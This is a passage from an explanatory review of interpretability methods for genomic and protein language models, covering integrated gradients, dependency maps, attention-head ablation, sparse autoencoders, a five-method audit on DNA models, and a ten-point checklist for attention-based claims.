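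A biologist who wants to silence the gene with one mutation needs the mutagenesis result, which is that no single mutation will do it. The equal split is more useful to someone who asks where the predicted activity comes from, but it depends on the baseline. If the baseline already had an intact second motif, both scores would be 0.

Biological inputs also cause trouble because they are discrete. A path from A to G passes through inputs that are half A and half G, which the model never saw in training, and Nagai and colleagues note that this adds noise to the scores. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) reports that the problem is worse for some models of human genetic variation, which look up a learned vector for 0, 1 or 2 copies of a variant. They have no vector for 0.5 copies, so researchers have to draw the path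 between the vectors, and different paths give different scores.

A common shortcut scores each variant separately while holding the others fixed, but this breaks completeness when variants interact. If a model outputs 1 when a person has both of two variants and 0 otherwise, removing either variant from someone with both lowers the output by 1. The two scores add up to 2, although the output differs by only 1 from a baseline with neither variant.

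Niwarthana and colleagues instead build the path from the genotypes of real people in the training data, so that it moves from one person to a similar one until it reaches the patient. Their method did better than ordinary integrated gradients at finding variants that affected a model of Parkinson's disease. The path still passes through unobserved inputs between one person and the next, and the method offers little advantage when the people in the data are too different from one another.

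### Maps of dependencies between positions

The approach behind the categorical Jacobian, which recovers contacts in proteins, also works for DNA. Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025) use dependency maps to find functional DNA in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* reports dependencies among transcription factor binding sites and among splice sites, and signs of primate-specific constraints.

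Such a map gives direct evidence only of what the model's predictions of other bases depend on. Those predictions may have little to do with a separate one, such as a prediction of a gene's activity.

Positions can also predict each other for reasons other than function. If a sequence contains two copies of the same segment, a model may fill in one copy from the other, as ESM-3 does with repeats in proteins. The map would then link the two copies even if they never interact in the cell.

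### Switching off parts of the network

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recommends using attention maps to form hypotheses and ablation to test them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small to examine how such tests can go wrong. In the main task, a prompt lists four words and then repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth.

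Huang first found an error in existing code for removing individual attention heads. The outputs of a layer's 12 heads sit side by side in one vector until the output matrix mixes them. The code zeroed one head's positions after this mixing, which removed a little of every head's contribution. The measured effects had a correlation of 0.057 with the effects of removing heads correctly, and the five heads ranked most important by the faulty method included none of the five ranked highest by the correct one.

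The choice of measure matters too. GPT-2 completed 99.5% of the word lists correctly and solved none of the comparison arithmetic problems. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, and near 100% it does not show a loss of confidence unless the top answer changes. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer.

Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half:

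| Heads removed, one at a time | Average drop in log-probability |
|---|---|
| The five chosen heads | 0.412 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 |
| Random heads from any layer | 0.029 |

A drop of 0.412 means that the right answer's probability fell to about two thirds of its earlier value. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an effect when removed. But removing the chosen heads also harmed arithmetic, and the difference between the two tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger run). The experiment shows that GPT-2's predictions depend on these heads, but not that the heads specialise in copying. Similarly, removing a head that harms a protein model's predictions at binding sites might harm its predictions everywhere.

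Setting a head's output to zero also gives later layers a value they may never have received in training. Replacing the output with the head's average disturbs them less. In Geneformer, Kendiukhov instead made all the attention weights equal but kept the value vectors. This tests whether the pattern in the map matters, while removing the whole head tests the pattern and the content together. With all of these methods, other heads can still compensate for the change.

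### Sparse autoencoders

A single head or neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network that turns a vector x from one layer of the model into a much longer list z, in which most numbers are zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,z+b_{dec}$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k z_k$$

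where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second pushes the numbers in z towards zero. Each number in z is the strength of one feature. Researchers then look at where a feature is active and try to name it.

There are too many features to study by hand. The autoencoder in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) has 16,384 features, 64 of which are active at each residue, and GPT-5 agents wrote the feature descriptions. Researchers can still do this work manually for narrower questions, according to *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*.

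A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the vectors' variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

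They also trained autoencoders on language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These did almost as well as normal autoencoders on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily the features could be described and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. In one version, the feature vectors could turn up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, which leaves room for real learning. Even so, the standard tests cannot distinguish a good set of features from a much poorer one. Training each autoencoder took about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

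Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, show that statistical significance can mean little with so many features. They trained autoencoders with 10,240 features on layers of ESM2-8M and tested whether the local shape of the protein chain predicts where each feature is active. After correction for the number of features, the prediction was significant for 84% to 94% of features in the three layers they report. But for 82% to 95% of those features, the area under the precision-recall curve was below 0.3, where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.01. Shape is therefore related to where most features are active, but it predicts this accurately for only a few.

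The comparison was also fairly easy to beat. Setlur and colleagues shuffled the active residues within each protein, which breaks up any continuous stretch of them. Neighbouring residues have similar surroundings, so moving whole stretches along the chain would have been a stricter test.

In single-cell models, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) matched 29% to 59% of features in Geneformer and scGPT to entries in biological databases, but found little sign that the models had learned which genes regulate which. Such matches are evidence only that a model contains the information. Testing whether a prediction depends on a feature requires switching that feature off. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) switches features off and measures how features in later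 layers change.

### An audit of five methods on DNA models

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, compared DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, *in silico* mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian on models that predict whether a transcription factor binds to a stretch of DNA. They used three models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3), and five transcription factors that posed different difficulties. More than 88,000 of the sequences had a binding site at a known position.

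The methods often ranked the bases differently. The highest average rank correlation between any two methods was 0.373, for mutagenesis and LIME, and the correlation between integrated gradients and the Jacobian was −0.021. The methods agreed more on the top 20 bases. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients overlapped most, with a Jaccard similarity (the number of bases in both lists divided by the number in at least one) of 0.494. Two lists of 20 with that similarity share about 13 bases, although Zhou and colleagues describe this as agreement on fewer than half of the top bases.

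Deletion and insertion tests came next. A deletion test masks bases from the highest-scored to the lowest and records the predicted probability at each step. If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.28. A worse ranking might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, an average of 0.56. An insertion test starts from a fully masked sequence and restores the bases in the same order, so a higher average is better.

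No method was consistently best. For CTCF on NTv3, mutagenesis lowered the probability fastest in the deletion test. Integrated gradients did best for most of the transcription factors, but its results varied widely between sequences. For SP1 and TBP, the probability stayed close to 1 in the deletion test regardless of which method was used for the ranking.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that no method found what drives those predictions. But if the probability stays near 1 throughout, the model still predicts binding when most of the sequence is masked, and no ranking could do well on such a model. The choice of masking symbol may therefore partly explain the result. Niwarthana and colleagues addressed this problem by testing two kinds of replacement with opposite biases. Their method came first under one and performed about as well as a Shapley method under the other.

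Finally, Zhou and colleagues checked whether the highest-scored stretch of DNA overlapped the known binding site. An overlap of 1 is perfect. The results in the table are for NTv3.

| Transcription factor | Reason for choosing it | Model's accuracy | Typical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif | 95.0% | Medians above 0.5 |
| MAX | Clear motif | 88.5% | Medians of 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short motif | 94.1% | Medians of 0.2 to 0.4, near 0 for the Jacobian |
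| SP1 | Binds GC-rich DNA | 87.2% | Close to 0 |
| TBP | Binds AT-rich DNA | 85.3% | Close to 0 |

The model was almost as accurate on GATA1 as on CTCF, but the methods located GATA1's sites much less well, so high accuracy does not guarantee that an explanation will find the motif. Zhou and colleagues think base composition caused the methods' errors on SP1 and TBP, but the model itself could equally have relied on base composition. If NTv3 recognised SP1's targets by their high GC content, a map that highlighted GC-rich DNA outside the site would be faithful to the model even if it did not overlap the site at all.

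The Jacobian was at a disadvantage in all these tests because it measures how bases predict one another, but the models had to predict binding. Zhou and colleagues did not test attention, so the audit does not show whether it would have done better or worse than the other methods.

In a survey of 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 on interpretable machine learning in genomics, researchers used a language model to extract the details and checked 100 papers by hand. Of the 3,575 papers, 86% used only one method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection, and most reported one to three successful examples. Only 2.81%, about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments to test an explanation.

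Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least three methods of different kinds and stopping if the results strongly disagree. Applied strictly, this rule would stop nearly every analysis in their audit, as well as the two-motif example, where mutagenesis and integrated gradients disagree but are both correct. A more sensible approach is to choose the method that fits the question and then test its ranking against a random one.

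### Ten checks for a claim based on attention

The same standards apply to a claim based on an attention map. The checks below are listed roughly in order of increasing effort, so a claim that fails an early check does not need to be tested in the laboratory.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| 1. State whether the claim is about information, dependence or biology | The evidence supports one claim and the conclusion makes another |
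| 2. Choose layers, heads and thresholds on separate data | The result shrinks or disappears on new data |
| 3. Compare with the background rate and with matched controls | The enrichment shrinks as the controls become more similar |
| 4. Compare with a trivial baseline, such as conservation, distance or base composition | The baseline does as well or better |
| 5. Add attention to that baseline | Predictions do not improve |
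| 6. Change the input or switch off the head, and do the same to random positions or heads | The output hardly changes, or changes as much for the random ones |
| 7. Repeat with other random seeds | The map changes although accuracy does not |
| 8. Run the analysis on data with a known answer | The method misses a signal that is certainly there |
| 9. Report every case, including failures | The paper shows a few good examples without saying how many it examined |
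| 10. Test the prediction in the laboratory | Positions with low scores matter as often as those with high scores |

Checks 4 and 5 can give different results. In the single-cell screens, attention had a strong score but added nothing to the baseline. A method with a weak score may still add something that the baseline lacks.

### An enrichment that disappears

A hypothetical study of a protein model with 144 heads shows how the second and third checks work. One head has 1,000 strong attention weights, and 150 of them fall on binding sites. Binding sites make up 4.8% of residues, the background rate that Bulloni and colleagues cite, so 48 would be expected there by chance. The head seems to attend preferentially to binding sites, by a factor of 3.1.

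But binding sites tend to be conserved, meaning they change little in evolution, so the head might simply attend to conserved residues. To check, the researcher replaces each strongly attended residue with a random one that is equally conserved. On average, 140 of these 1,000 replacements are in binding sites. Against this baseline, the factor falls from 3.1 to 1.07, and the number of extra hits falls from 102 to 10. Chance could easily produce 10 extra hits, since the standard deviation is about 11.

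The head's attention still correlates with binding sites. What the researcher can no longer say is that it carries information about binding beyond conservation.

The researcher also has to allow for having picked the best of 144 heads. If every head had 1,000 strong weights and no preference beyond conservation, about 27 would reach 150 hits by chance, and the best would typically reach about 170. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 144, which gives 0.00035. A head would then need roughly 180 hits to pass.

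The correction can't make up for a poor comparison. A count of 150 is 15 standard deviations above an expected 48, so it would pass the test even with thousands of heads. These figures also treat the 1,000 weights as independent, but many may point to the same few residues. Resampling whole proteins instead of single weights would account for this overlap.

If the researcher estimates significance by shuffling, 100 shuffles cannot give a p-value below about 0.01, and reaching the corrected threshold requires nearly 2,900. A more efficient method is to record the best score among all 144 heads in each shuffle and compare the real best head's score with those. The researcher can also avoid the correction by choosing the head on half of the proteins and testing it on the other half.

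### From the model to the laboratory

A dependence claim also requires an intervention, and the random controls matter as much as the intervention itself. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) gives a good example, although it concerns features instead of heads. Its researchers trained a model to generate protein segments that activate 30 chosen features, then used a separate program to predict where in the cell the proteins would go:

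| Target | Original model | 30 random features | 30 features typical of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| P-body | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

For the nucleolus, the control shows that the choice of features mattered. For P-bodies (small clusters of RNA and protein), the chosen features did worse than no intervention. The scores for random features had standard deviations (0.28 and 0.40) larger than their averages across three training runs, so a single run could have given a very different impression.

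Large models are usually too expensive to retrain from scratch, but researchers can repeat the fine-tuning with new random seeds or compare models that others trained separately. If a head in one model has no fixed counterpart in another, they should repeat the whole head-selection procedure in each model instead of looking for the same head number.

The easiest way to test a method against a known answer is to plant the answer in the data. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports training scGPT from scratch on artificial cells whose gene network was completely known. Niwarthana and colleagues' test is more realistic because they kept real human genotypes, which preserved the correlations between nearby variants, and invented only the rule that links variants to disease. The planted signal should be about as weak as the real one probably is, because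 a method that finds a strong signal may still miss a weak one.

Zhou and colleagues advise choosing targets for laboratory tests at random from the whole range of scores and registering the choice in advance. Testing only the ten highest-scored positions could show that they matter, but not that they matter more than lower-scored ones. Some experiments avoid the choice by testing every position. *Multi-scale dissection, compaction and derivatization of mammalian developmental enhancers* designed every single-base mutant of 300-base enhancers, 900 for each. *Single-cell spatial multi-omics and deep learning dissect enhancer-driven gene regulatory networks* used laboratory data of this kind on six enhancers to check its model's *in silico* mutagenesis.
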